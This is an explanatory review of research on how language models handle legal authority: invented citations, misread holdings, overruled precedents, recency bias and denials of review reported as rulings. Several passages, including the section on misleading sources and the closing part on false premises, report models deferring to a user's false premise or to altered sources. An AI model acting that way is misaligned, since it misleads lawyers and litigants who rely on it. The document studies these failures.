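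Dahl and colleagues also measured whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy. They estimated confidence by sampling ten more answers to each question and counting how many agreed with the first. All four models were overconfident overall. GPT-4 made the fewest errors, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 19 percentage points, compared with 10 for GPT-3.5 and 6 for PaLM 2.

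The headline rates overstate the risk in one respect, because the researchers chose cases at random. Most were obscure, and few users ask a chatbot who wrote a little-known trial court opinion. The models did better on Supreme Court cases than on lower court cases, and error rates fell sharply for the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court decisions. But errors were most common for the Court's oldest and newest cases, and people asking about fast-changing law usually need the newest.

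### Legal research tools with access to case law

In 2023 and 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters released research tools that retrieve material from the companies' own legal databases before answering, and advertised them as a remedy for hallucination. Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. For comparison, they tested GPT-4 without retrieval.

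They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered the list publicly before running the test, so that they could not pick questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. There were four types:

- 80 general research questions, including questions from practice bar exams and questions about well-known doctrines.
- 70 questions whose answer depends on the place or the date.
- 22 questions with a false premise.
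- 30 questions about simple facts, such as the author of an opinion.

People with legal training graded every answer by hand. Another grader, using only the written instructions, gave the same final label as the original graders for 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

The last two columns of the table compare results for the 70 questions about place or date with those for the other 132, using the paper's counts for each question type.

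| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, place or date | Hallucinated, other questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 19% | 16% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 26% | 12% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 41% | 28% |
| GPT-4 without retrieval | 49% | 8% | 43% | 49% | 40% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same overall hallucination rate for different reasons. Lexis+ AI usually gave an accurate answer, while Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only articles by the company's lawyers, mostly gave an incomplete one. If incomplete answers are excluded, 21% of the remaining answers from Lexis+ AI were hallucinations, compared with 46% from Ask Practical Law AI, 44% from Westlaw and 47% from GPT-4. A tool's hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of questions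 it answered.

Two features of the test affect the comparison. The researchers instructed GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably led it to give firm but wrong answers. An answer also failed if it contained any false statement, so longer answers had more chances to fail, and Westlaw's averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

The researchers also made the questions difficult on purpose, to test the companies' marketing claims, so the rates are not estimates of how often the tools failed in everyday use. They ran the tests between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon afterwards.

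### Circuit splits and recent changes

The 70 questions about place or date are the closest this study comes to unsettled law. Thirty came from questions the Supreme Court had answered between 2000 and 2019, 19 concerned circuit splits, 11 concerned recent changes in the law of one circuit, and ten concerned local court rules. All four systems did worse on these 70 questions than on the rest.

GPT-4 hallucinated on 12 of the 19 circuit-split questions and nine of the 11 questions about recent changes in the law. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on six questions in each group, and Lexis+ AI on three in each. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on seven of the circuit-split questions and gave incomplete answers to 11, leaving one accurate answer. The groups are too small to rank the tools precisely, but retrieval clearly helped with questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong without it.

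Each circuit-split question asked for the rule in one named circuit. One of the questions about recent changes also named a circuit, asking whether a private person can sue under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act in the Eighth Circuit. Such questions have a definite answer even when circuits disagree, so a tool could answer all 19 correctly without mentioning the disagreement. The study therefore shows how well the tools found the law of a particular jurisdiction, but not whether they would warn a user who named no jurisdiction that the answer varies.

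Lexis+ AI made the opposite mistake in one answer, reporting a settled question as open. The question was what employees in the Eleventh Circuit must prove to show that an employer retaliated against them for taking medical or family leave. The answer stated that the court had not definitively ruled on the standard of causation, even though it cited the controlling decision, *Lapham v. Walgreen Co.* The tool had set that decision beside older trial court rulings, as if a disagreement between a court of appeals and the trial courts below it left the question undecided.

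Another example shows how quickly an answer key can go out of date. Ask Practical Law AI answered that people under domestic violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit. According to the article it cited, the Fifth Circuit had struck down the federal ban on gun possession by people under these orders, so the graders marked the answer as a hallucination. In June 2024, after the test ended, the Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit, so grading the same answer today would require a different key.

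### Why the tools misread cases

Finding the right case doesn't guarantee a correct account of it. An opinion usually describes the facts, the ruling below and each side's arguments before it reaches the court's own conclusion. Taken alone, a sentence from one of the earlier parts can look like a holding. Many of the errors that Magesh and colleagues describe are of this kind:

- **The ruling below.** Westlaw's tool reported that Alaska's highest court had disallowed claims for purely emotional harm from a misdiagnosis. That was the trial court's ruling, and Alaska's highest court had reversed it.
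- **A party's statement.** A judge wrote that the company behind the online game *Second Life* had announced that it would recognize players' intellectual property. Westlaw's tool turned this into a ruling that the court itself recognized such rights.
- **A law that the court struck down.** Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against unauthorized camping on state land and cited a decision that mentions it. In that decision, Missouri's highest court had invalidated the law.

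Westlaw's tool made a more complicated error about the federal statute on supervised release, which governs people after they leave prison. It reported that a Tenth Circuit decision had recognized the statute as unconstitutional, but the court had rejected the defendant's argument that it was. In doing so, the court had discussed *United States v. Haymond* (2019), in which the Supreme Court found one application of one subsection unconstitutional without a majority opinion. The tool's answer thus turned that narrow decision into a ruling against the whole statute and attributed it to the Tenth Circuit.

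The tools also confused the ranks of courts. One answer from Westlaw's tool described the Nebraska Supreme Court as reversing the US Supreme Court on a point of federal law, which it has no power to do. Another attributed a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel's view to the full court, which had overruled the panel on that point. Similar confusion can lead a tool to cite an overruled case as good law.

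Magesh and colleagues looked for causes by comparing each answer with the documents the tool had retrieved. They identified four, and a single hallucination could have several:

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The answer relied on a source that did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
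| The model reasoned wrongly from what it had | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Searching often requires legal reasoning. One question described a plane crash and asked whether a judge should grant the airline's motion to dismiss. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. A lawyer would have seen that the question was about negligence and searched for that.

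Search was less often the cause of errors in Westlaw's tool. The tool frequently found a useful document and then described it wrongly, so a better search engine would have fixed only some of its errors. The companies do not reveal which passages the model received, so the researchers could not tell whether it failed to use the sentence containing the holding or was never given it.

### Invented citations in 2026

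Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested whether newer models still invent cases. They gave eight ChatGPT models the same 92 requests to draft legal documents, similar to ones that had got people into trouble in court, and looked up the more than 8,000 citations the models produced. They counted a citation as false if no such case existed or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases.

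About 25% of citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best versions of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, the newest model tested, from November 2025. That is a statistically significant increase over the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The test includes no models released in 2026, so it can't show whether the rise has continued.

Small rates add up over a whole document. If each citation has a chance *p* of being false, and the errors are independent, then the chance that a document with *n* citations contains at least one false citation is:

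P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If errors were independent, a document with ten citations would have a 94% chance of containing at least one error at GPT-3.5's rate, 12% at GPT-4o's lowest rate and 49% at GPT-5.1's. Errors probably cluster in some documents, which would make the real figures lower. But newer models also put more citations in each document and cite lesser-known cases, which take longer to check. Liu and colleagues found more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations, and the number was still growing.

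In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) gave 21 models a harder task without access to search. They described the legal problem in each of 1,000 real opinions and asked for the authorities the court had cited. They scored the answers with F1, which resembles the F2 score in *InsufficiencyBench* but weights precision and recall equally. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, with 6.8 out of 100.

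A real and relevant case counted as a miss if the court had not cited it, and answers generally had to fit into about 300 words, so the score doesn't mean that 93% of the citations were invented. The benchmark's more useful finding is that low-scoring answers on the recall tasks usually named a specific case or citation instead of expressing uncertainty. This was true of more than 94% of those answers for 20 of the 21 models, and 89% for GPT-5 mini.

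Chen and colleagues then told three smaller models not to guess if they were uncertain about a citation. The share of low-scoring answers that gave a specific authority fell from 100% to 63% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 90% to 70% for Qwen3 14B, but hardly changed for Mistral 7B. The instruction made the first two models safer to use, but none of the three got noticeably more citations right.

### Real cases, false propositions

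Liu and colleagues' rates of 1.23% and 6.57% exclude citations to real cases that do not support the model's claim. Magesh and colleagues count those as hallucinations too, so the rates under their definition must be at least as high and are probably higher.

*Jakes v. Youngblood*, a federal lawsuit in Pennsylvania, shows why the omission matters. In a 2025 motion, the defendant's lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* (2007) for the rule that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. *Blackwell* is a real decision of a Pennsylvania appeals court, but according to Liu and colleagues it contains nothing about identifying the defamatory words in a complaint. Checking only that the case existed would not have revealed the error, and a judge who accepted the false rule might have thrown out a valid claim.

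Software can help catch such errors. Liu and colleagues built a test set of 1,300 short texts. Of these, 1,000 were excerpts from real appeal briefs, and the researchers planted errors in half of them. The other 300 were statements of holdings that models had written for Dahl and colleagues' study. When the researchers checked these 300 by hand, they could confirm only 42 as correct.

Their best checking system used GPT-5 with tools for searching legal databases. It found 82.8% of the errors overall and was reliable at spotting nonexistent cases and mismatched names. Its recall, the share of errors it caught, was lower for some subtler types:

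- 84.0% for cases that did not support the claim.
- 82.6% for quotations with a word or two changed.
- 18.2% for wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack the page numbers of the printed reports.

The system also raised many false alarms. Only about half of the citations it flagged contained a planted or confirmed error, based on the precision of about 48% implied by its recall and its overall F1 score of 60.5%. Outside the test set, it found several real citation errors in state supreme court briefs that predate language models. A person still has to read each flagged case to check whether the error is real, and people without a lawyer often can't access the commercial databases that would make this easier.

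## Whether models know that a precedent is no longer good law

A citation can be real and correctly quoted but still useless because a later court has overruled the case. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson list five types of citation error in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, but citing an overruled case is not one of them. A brief that quoted the "undue burden" test from the overruled *Casey* decision word for word, with the right page number, would contain none of these errors.

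### A fact recorded in another document

In *House v. Mayo* (1945), the Supreme Court held that the certiorari statute gave it no power to review an appeals court's refusal to let a prisoner appeal. It overruled that decision in *Hohn v. United States* (1998). As with *Humphrey's Executor*, the old opinion doesn't show that it was overruled, and neither do the opinions and briefs that treated *House* as law for 53 years. Later documents also still quote overruled cases, for instance to explain the history of a rule.

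A language model can learn what *House* held from any document that repeats the holding, but to learn that *House* is no longer good law, it has to connect those documents with the opinion in *Hohn* and give that one opinion more weight than all the rest. Training to predict text does not rank documents by legal authority. Enough commentary can make up for this, as with *Casey*, but few people write about *House*.

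Ordinary reversals on appeal attract even less commentary. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites an estimate that higher courts reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions. The researchers considered letting their search tool for public defenders search all state and federal case law, but judged that too unreliable without information about which opinions were still good law. The tool instead searches the defenders' own briefs, internal documents and public directives, some of which contain alerts about overturned cases.

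### Finding an overruling in the text

The task should be easier when the model has the overruling decision in front of it. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested this with 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases. They included a pair only if a majority of the Court had expressly overruled the earlier case. They gave five models the full text of the later decision, typically about 17,600 words long, and set three tasks:

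1. Name every case that this decision overruled.
2. Say whether this decision overruled a particular earlier case. The choices were "true", "false" and "unknown", and the right answer was always "true".
3. Say whether the earlier case overruled the later one. The right answer was always "false", and the dates alone prove it.

| Model | Named the overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reversed claim |
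| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2% | 1% | 97% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on simple cues such as dates and do not follow the legal reasoning. The last column is only weak evidence for this, because a model that answered "false" to every question would also score 100%. GPT-5 wrongly answered "false" to 55 of the 236 questions in the second task, so a general tendency to answer "false" may have raised its score in the third.

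Gemini 2.5 Pro's 42% also understates its reliability. The model answered "unknown" 131 times and was right in 100 of its 105 definite answers. GPT-5 answered "unknown" three times and was right in 178 of the other 233 cases. A lawyer might reasonably prefer Gemini here, because "unknown" gives the lawyer a reason to check a citator, unlike a confident "false".

Both models did worse on older decisions. GPT-5 named the overruled case for 82% of decisions since 1954, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35% of earlier ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell less across the same groups, from 75% to 72% to 65%. The oldest group has only 17 pairs, so GPT-5's 35% is six correct answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to archaic language and to training text that is mostly modern. The models may also have remembered well-known modern overrulings without needing the opinion. The experiment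 can't rule this out because every prompt included the opinion.

Some wrong answers were incomplete, such as a response that named only one of the two decisions *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled. Others were impossible. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered that *Garland v. Washington* (1914) had overruled *Miles v. Graham* (1925).

Giving the model less to read may help. In the Free Law Project's citator trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model than GPT-5, read only the sentences around each citation. It found more than 90% of the 149 overruled decisions in a set of about 1,000. But the prompts also defined "overruling", listed the ways an opinion might refer to the case, and included worked examples, so the shorter text may not be the reason for the better result.

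Gao reports that only Mistral Large had a precision above 80%. Claude's precision was therefore at most 80%, so its 135 or more correct flags came with at least 34 false ones, a false-alarm rate of about 4%. False alarms matter more in ordinary use, where overrulings are much rarer than in the test. Suppose one citation in 200 is an overruling. Among 10,000 citations, a model that finds 90% of overrulings and has a 4% false-alarm rate would catch 45 of the 50 overrulings and wrongly flag 398 other citations, so only about one flag in ten would be right.

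### Measuring how bad a mistake is

Most negative treatment of a precedent does not overrule it. A later court may instead criticize the decision, decline to extend it, or distinguish it by finding that the new facts are different enough for the old rule not to apply. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested four models on 239 citations that the legal researcher Paul Hellyer had labelled for a 2018 study of commercial citators. The highest scores were 79.1% with five broad categories, by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 67.7% with the narrower labels that citators use, by GPT-5-mini.

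These scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would score 65% on the broad categories. That answer was acceptable for 156 of the 239 citations.

Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. Demir and Canbaz therefore put the categories on a scale of severity: neutral (1), conflict noted (2), limited or distinguished (3), criticized or questioned (4) and invalidated (5). They then average the distance between the model's category and the correct one:

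Average Severity Error = (sum of |predicted severity − correct severity|) / number of citations

In this invented example, two models each classify the same five citations and make one mistake:

| Correct category | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invalidated (5) | Invalidated, error 0 | Neutral, error 4 |
| Criticized or questioned (4) | Limited or distinguished, error 1 | Criticized or questioned, error 0 |
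| Limited or distinguished (3) | Limited or distinguished, error 0 | Limited or distinguished, error 0 |
| Limited or distinguished (3) | Limited or distinguished, error 0 | Limited or distinguished, error 0 |
| Neutral (1) | Neutral, error 0 | Neutral, error 0 |
| **Average Severity Error** | 1/5 = 0.2 | 4/5 = 0.8 |

Both models are 80% accurate, but Model B's mistake could lead a lawyer to rely on an overruled case, and its error score is four times as high.

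On the real citations, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest error on the broad categories, 0.39. The measure favors guesses near the middle of the scale. Always answering "limited or distinguished" would give an error of at most 0.61, lower than the 0.71 that Qwen3 30B scored when its prompt included examples. The measure also penalizes wrongly labelling a sound case "invalidated" as much as missing an overruling, although the first mistake usually just wastes a lawyer's time.

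Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized 21 of the 30 invalidated precedents. The category that matters most for unsettled law is citations in which a court noted a conflict between authorities. The model found 12 of the 16 citations of this kind, but only about a third of the conflicts it reported were real.

One of the model's errors resembles the commercial tools' tendency to confuse a party's argument with a holding. A court had corrected a claimant's overbroad reading of *Kail v. Heckler* (1984), and the model misread this as the court narrowing *Kail* itself. The paper describes the models' input as selected paragraphs in one place and as the whole opinion in another, so it is unclear whether the models also had to find the relevant passage.

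Some disagreements with the answer key are not errors. One court refused to follow *In re Matthews* (1984) because its rule led to "unintended and inequitable results". The key labels this "not followed" and the model chose "criticized", but both labels are defensible. The Free Law Project is building a larger benchmark for citators. When Gao described the work in *Citator Expert Annotation Project*, volunteers had read more than 7,600 citations in over 180 Supreme Court cases. At least two legal experts review each case, and a third breaks ties. Even so, the project needs an "Ambiguous" category for citations on which the experts cannot agree.

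### How often answers cite dead law

In 2026, Eric Swidey of Third Wave Systems measured how often models rely on cases that are no longer good law when answering ordinary legal questions. He put the same questions to Grok-3, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview and collected 805 citations. He matched 441 of them to cases in CourtListener, the Free Law Project's public database. Some of the rest may be real, because the database has gaps. Demir and Canbaz found only 239 of the 329 opinions they looked for there. Models from two developers then checked later opinions for signs of negative treatment. They found it for 30 of the 441 citations, or 6.8%, and disagreed about another 17.

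Swidey checked the method on 64 Supreme Court cases known to be overruled. The first stage caught 96.9% of them, and the full process confirmed or flagged them all. This shows that the method rarely misses an overruling, but not how often it wrongly flags a case that is still good law. At a false-alarm rate of 4%, it would wrongly flag about 18 of 441 good citations, although requiring two models to agree should lower that rate. The 30 also include cases that later courts "otherwise negatively treated", so some may still be good law.

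Grok-3 invented no cases but had the highest rate of dead law, 7.9%. Swidey reports an inverse correlation across the four models between the rates of invented cases and dead law, but four models are too few to establish one. If each model supplied about 110 of the verified citations, the gap between the highest rate of dead law and the lowest (5.8%) is only two or three citations. Even if the two rates were unrelated, the model with the fewest invented cases would have the most dead law one time in four. Claude Opus 4.7, which Swidey tested separately, had 0.5% invented cases and 6.1% dead law, which does not fit the pattern well.

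The correlation could still be real. A model that keeps to famous cases will seldom invent one, and later courts are more likely to have revisited a famous case. Grok-3's result does show that a model can avoid inventing cases and still cite ones that are no longer good law. Swidey argues that such citations are the greater malpractice risk because they pass every superficial check.

### When the old rule still applies

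Models also make the opposite mistake and apply a new rule to events that the old one governs. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives the example of a German police officer who ordered a blood test for a suspected drunk driver on March 3, 2017, without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful, but a change to the statute that took effect that August would have allowed it, so a model that applies today's version gets the case wrong. Prior and colleagues call this recency bias. It differs from staleness, where a model applies an old rule because the law changed after its training cutoff.

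*CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) tested for the same problem in Korean law. Each of its 100 questions summarized a judgment and described a change in the law; in 48 questions, the change was a reversal of precedent. The model had to work out when the act and the trial must have happened for a court to reach the same result. With low reasoning effort, GPT-5 was right 75% of the time when the new rule governed and 43% when the old one did. High effort raised these figures only to 77% and 49%. Gemini 3 Flash did better, with 82% and 72%.

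Another 100 questions described a change in how courts decided an issue and asked for the cause. Gemini 3 Flash was right 90% of the time when the text of the law had changed, but 45% when the highest court had reversed a precedent. GPT-5 was right 71% and 54% of the time. Random guessing would give 25%. This fits the idea that models find changes in case law harder to recognize than changes in statutes, though only 26 questions concerned precedent. Jung and colleagues also left out gradual or disputed changes, which are probably even harder.

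Models apply the wrong version of a law even when they know the rules about timing. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from after the Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, and asked nine models which provisions governed a sample of the disputes. All nine scored above 0.70 when the Code applied and below 0.25 when an older statute did. But they could tell old provisions from new ones at least 88% of the time, and they correctly answered more than 80% of general questions about which version applies when. A hint about the timing rules raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the older-law cases from about 0.14 to about 0.50.

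Prior and colleagues got good results with a system that extracts the date of the events from the question and retrieves only the provisions in force on that date, so the model doesn't have to choose between versions of the law. Ordinary web search helped less reliably and often led the models to newer law.

### When a source is wrong about what is in force

A model that retrieves sources depends on the information in them about a law's validity. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,127 multiple-choice questions about pairs of EU acts, for example where one act repeals another or extends its validity. The models answered from memory, then with the two real documents, and then with versions the researchers had altered to mislead, for instance by changing the date a rule took effect.

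| Model | From memory | With true sources | With misleading sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |

Guessing among four options would score 25%, and most of the models scored lower than that when given the misleading sources, even though the prompt allowed them to disregard material that seemed misleading. GPT-OSS 120B must have changed a correct answer to a wrong one on at least 49% of the questions.

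Molfetta and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that larger models defer more to false authority. The larger GPT-OSS model did about as badly as the smaller one, and the larger Qwen3 model resisted slightly better than the smaller one. Llama 3.1 8B resisted best, but it also gained the least from true sources, so it may rely less on any source.

Checking the law's status in a separate, reliable record is safer than having a model always rely on its memory over its sources. Relying on memory would protect the model from a false date, but would also make it miss a genuine overruling that came after its training cutoff.

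### What a citator lookup would fix

A legal research system could look up every case it cites in a citator before showing its answer. This would catch most citations to expressly overruled decisions, such as Lexis+ AI's use of *Casey*, and the model would no longer have to recall or infer their status.

The lookup depends on an accurate record. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) studied this with internet standards, whose publisher keeps an official list of which document replaced which. Four models checked 48 answers that cited a replaced standard. With a correct record, each model caught at least 47 of these errors. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated standards as still in force. The models could also see the title, date and summary of both the old standard and its replacement.

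| Model | Errors caught without a record, of 24 | With the incomplete record | With a warning that the record was incomplete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The models did worse with an incomplete record than with none, because they relied on it instead of evidence they could otherwise use. The warning reversed most of this decline for three of them, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged eight of 48 standards that were still in force, up from none.

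Case law is probably harder because no official list records every overruling. Hellyer's 2018 study found that commercial citators also missed or mislabelled a substantial share of negative treatments.

Even a complete citator would leave several problems unsolved. It would correctly flag *Chevron*, but a model might then also discard earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron*, even though the Supreme Court expressly left those decisions in force. A flag also doesn't show which rule governed on the date of the events, so recency bias would remain and might get worse. And in early 2026, a citator could have marked *Humphrey's Executor* as doubtful, but a trial judge still had to follow it.

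A case's status also doesn't show whether the case supports the claim. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) showed models a passage from a court opinion with the description of a cited case's holding removed, and asked which of several holdings belonged there. For 1,670 of the questions, the correct answer was "none". Six generative models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. A citator check would not reveal that mistake, because the cited case could be good law.

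## Why a model can report a refusal as a ruling, and how to test for it

A citator entry may show that the Supreme Court denied review of a case, but a model has to interpret that entry correctly. Nobody appears to have published a study of how often models report such a denial as a ruling, so any explanation of why they might do so is an inference from related evidence.

The most closely related studies leave out denials of review. When Dahl and colleagues asked models whether a court had affirmed or reversed, they drew the cases from published opinions and dropped any with an ambiguous outcome. *LegalBench* (2023), a large collection of legal reasoning tests, includes 571 multiple-choice questions about Supreme Court cases. These are based on questions the Court had agreed to answer, so none of them tests whether a model can recognize a case the Court declined to hear.

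In *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, Taranukhin and Shwartz predict that existing benchmarks miss many answers that present a weak authority as controlling or ignore the stage a case has reached. They labelled 18 answers of their own to show that graders could tell such errors apart, but did not test any models.

Journalism provides a little direct evidence. In 2025, SCOTUSblog's *We're not there to provide entertainment. We're there to decide cases* repeated a 50-question test of ChatGPT from 2023 with three newer models. The full answers are in *We asked ChatGPT 50 questions about the Supreme Court*. GPT-4o explained denials correctly, adding that a denial "does not mean the justices agree with the lower court". Answers about dismissals as improvidently granted, which have the same legal effect, were less accurate. In 2023, ChatGPT answered that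 the Court might dismiss a case this way if it considered the lower court's decision correct. In 2025, o3-mini took the abbreviation "DIG" to mean that the Court was "actively digging into its merits". These are single answers from models that OpenAI has since replaced.

GPT-4o's correct definition doesn't show that it would describe a particular denial correctly. People who know what happened in a case still mistake a denial for a ruling. Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* that the Court turned down Stephen Thaler's petition without comment, then concludes that by doing so the Court "agreed with" the government and the court of appeals.

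### Errors in the text that models learn from

Bomboy is the editor in chief of the National Constitution Center, and his article is the kind of text from which a model learns about *Thaler*. Nelson makes similar claims in *SCOTUS Rejects Thaler’s Appeal*, published in a Syracuse University student journal. She writes that the refusal "makes clear" that AI-generated works cannot receive copyright, and that the Court's silence "effectively affirms" the Copyright Office's position. Borders and Patel (2026), in *Supreme Court lets 'human-only rule' for AI-Generated works stand*, describe the denial's effect with the verb "cements", which is easier to defend as a description of the practical position.

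Some teaching materials contain the error too. DocMcKee, a website for students, lists "Certiorari Denied" among the ways appellate courts treat earlier cases, alongside "Affirmed" and "Overruled". It defines a denial as "a neutral sort of treatment that upholds the decision of the lower court", although a treatment that upholds a decision is not neutral.

An online encyclopedia's entry on *Maryland v. Baltimore Radio Show* correctly states the rule that a denial of review is not a ruling on the merits, but presents it as the holding of a unanimous Court. The rule comes from an opinion Frankfurter wrote only for himself when the Court declined to hear the case. He complained there that the Court had to repeat its warning about denials "again and again", so the misreading is much older than language models.

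A model is probably more likely to repeat such errors when they are common in its training text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that models recalled a fact more reliably the more often it appeared in that text. Nobody seems to have counted how many documents misdescribe denials, but the count is feasible. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) estimated how much of the text in three large training collections supports disputed medical claims. In one of them, Dolma, 31% of the documents on vaccines and autism supported a link between the two. A researcher could search the same collections for documents about a particular denial and calculate what share call it a ruling.

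Accurate documents don't necessarily cancel out inaccurate ones. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), small models learned from text that contained each problem twice, once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one. The largest, with 86 million parameters, scored 59% on a measure of preference for the correct answer, where 50% means no preference. The models with 3.5 to 26 million parameters did no better than chance. Commercial chatbots are much larger, so their preference for correct answers may be much stronger. But the wrong answers behind the 59% figure were random, whereas people who misdescribe denials tend to make the same mistake in similar words, and a model could learn a consistent mistake more easily than a random one.

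Most denials attract no commentary. An obscure one may appear in the training text only once, as a line in an order list, and models are bad at remembering such facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the example that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from that training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Denials are easier to guess. The Court turns down about 99 petitions in 100, so a model that knows nothing about a petition will nearly always be right if it answers "denied". The risk is greater in well-known disputes, because people have written a lot about them and some of it is wrong.

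### Citations and headlines

Lawyers often add "cert. denied" when they cite a lower court's ruling. Nelson cites the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Thaler* this way (and misdates it to 2023). The phrase means that the losing side asked for review and didn't get it. It appears in the same place in a citation as "aff'd", which means that a higher court affirmed the ruling. Both usually follow rulings that the writer is relying on, so a model could come to associate either phrase with extra authority.

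Nobody has tested this, but an experiment from November 2026 suggests that short labels on past cases can influence some current models. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), seven models were shown similar past cases and decided whether to approve requests under written rules. Four followed the outcomes recorded on close variants of the request, and DeepSeek did so even when instructed not to rely on them. The researchers detected no such effect in Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol. The labels recorded how earlier requests had ended, not what a higher court had done, so the result shows only that the mechanism is plausible for some models.

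A model can also add such a phrase where it doesn't belong. Willison, a software developer, quotes on his blog from one of the fake opinions that ChatGPT produced in *Mata v. Avianca*. The passage cites *Kelly v. General Interior Construction* as a 2009 decision of an appeals court in Dallas, with the note "pet. denied", meaning that the Texas Supreme Court had refused to review the case. But the volume and page number belong to the Texas Supreme Court's own 2010 decision in *Kelly*, so ChatGPT had reported a ruling as a refusal, which is the reverse of the usual mistake.

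Headlines confuse a refusal to hear a case with a ruling more often than articles do. Dorf (2009), in *When Is a Cert Denial News?*, criticizes a Fox News headline that began "Supreme Court Strikes Down Case", about a man who claimed to be Elvis Presley's son. The article correctly reported that the Court had declined to review rulings against him. Similarly, the title of Cablefax's *Supremes OK with RS-DVR* suggests that the justices approved a service for recording television on a cable company's equipment, but the article's first sentence reports that they decided not to hear the case.

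Television news reported refusals as rulings long before chatbots existed. *Supreme Court Decided Today or Did It?* (Slotnick and Segal, 1994) examined all 41 stories about the Court's choice of cases on the networks' evening news during its 1989–90 terms. The networks covered the cases the Court agreed to hear credibly but were much less accurate about denials. A book chapter, *The Supreme Court Decided Today …* (Slotnick and Segal, 2009), quotes the Court's press officer, Toni House, who said she wanted to "smack" the anchor Dan Rather whenever he announced that the Court had "upheld" something.

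The four headlines about *Thaler* in Nelson's footnotes are better than that, though they vary. National Today's "Supreme Court Declines to Hear Case on Copyrighting AI-Generated Art" is accurate. Courthouse News wrote that the Court "denies appeal", which could lead a reader to think Thaler had argued his appeal and lost. Law360's "Justices Again Reject Bid for AI Copyright" could describe a denial or a ruling equally well. The Verge reported that the Court had declined to review the rule, but its headline begins "AI-generated art can't be copyrighted after", which suggests that the denial changed the law.

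Even careful wording can mislead. Dorf worries that readers who learn the Court "let stand" a ruling will think the justices decided it should stand. A model that has the whole article can use its accurate sentences to correct the headline, but not if a search engine returns only a list of titles.

### The user's question and the search results

A user who has seen one of these headlines may ask a question with a false premise, such as "Why did the Supreme Court uphold the human-authorship rule?" Dahl and colleagues found that the models they tested often accepted false premises. They explain that when the user is wrong, a model that sticks more closely to what the user wrote is more likely to contradict the facts.

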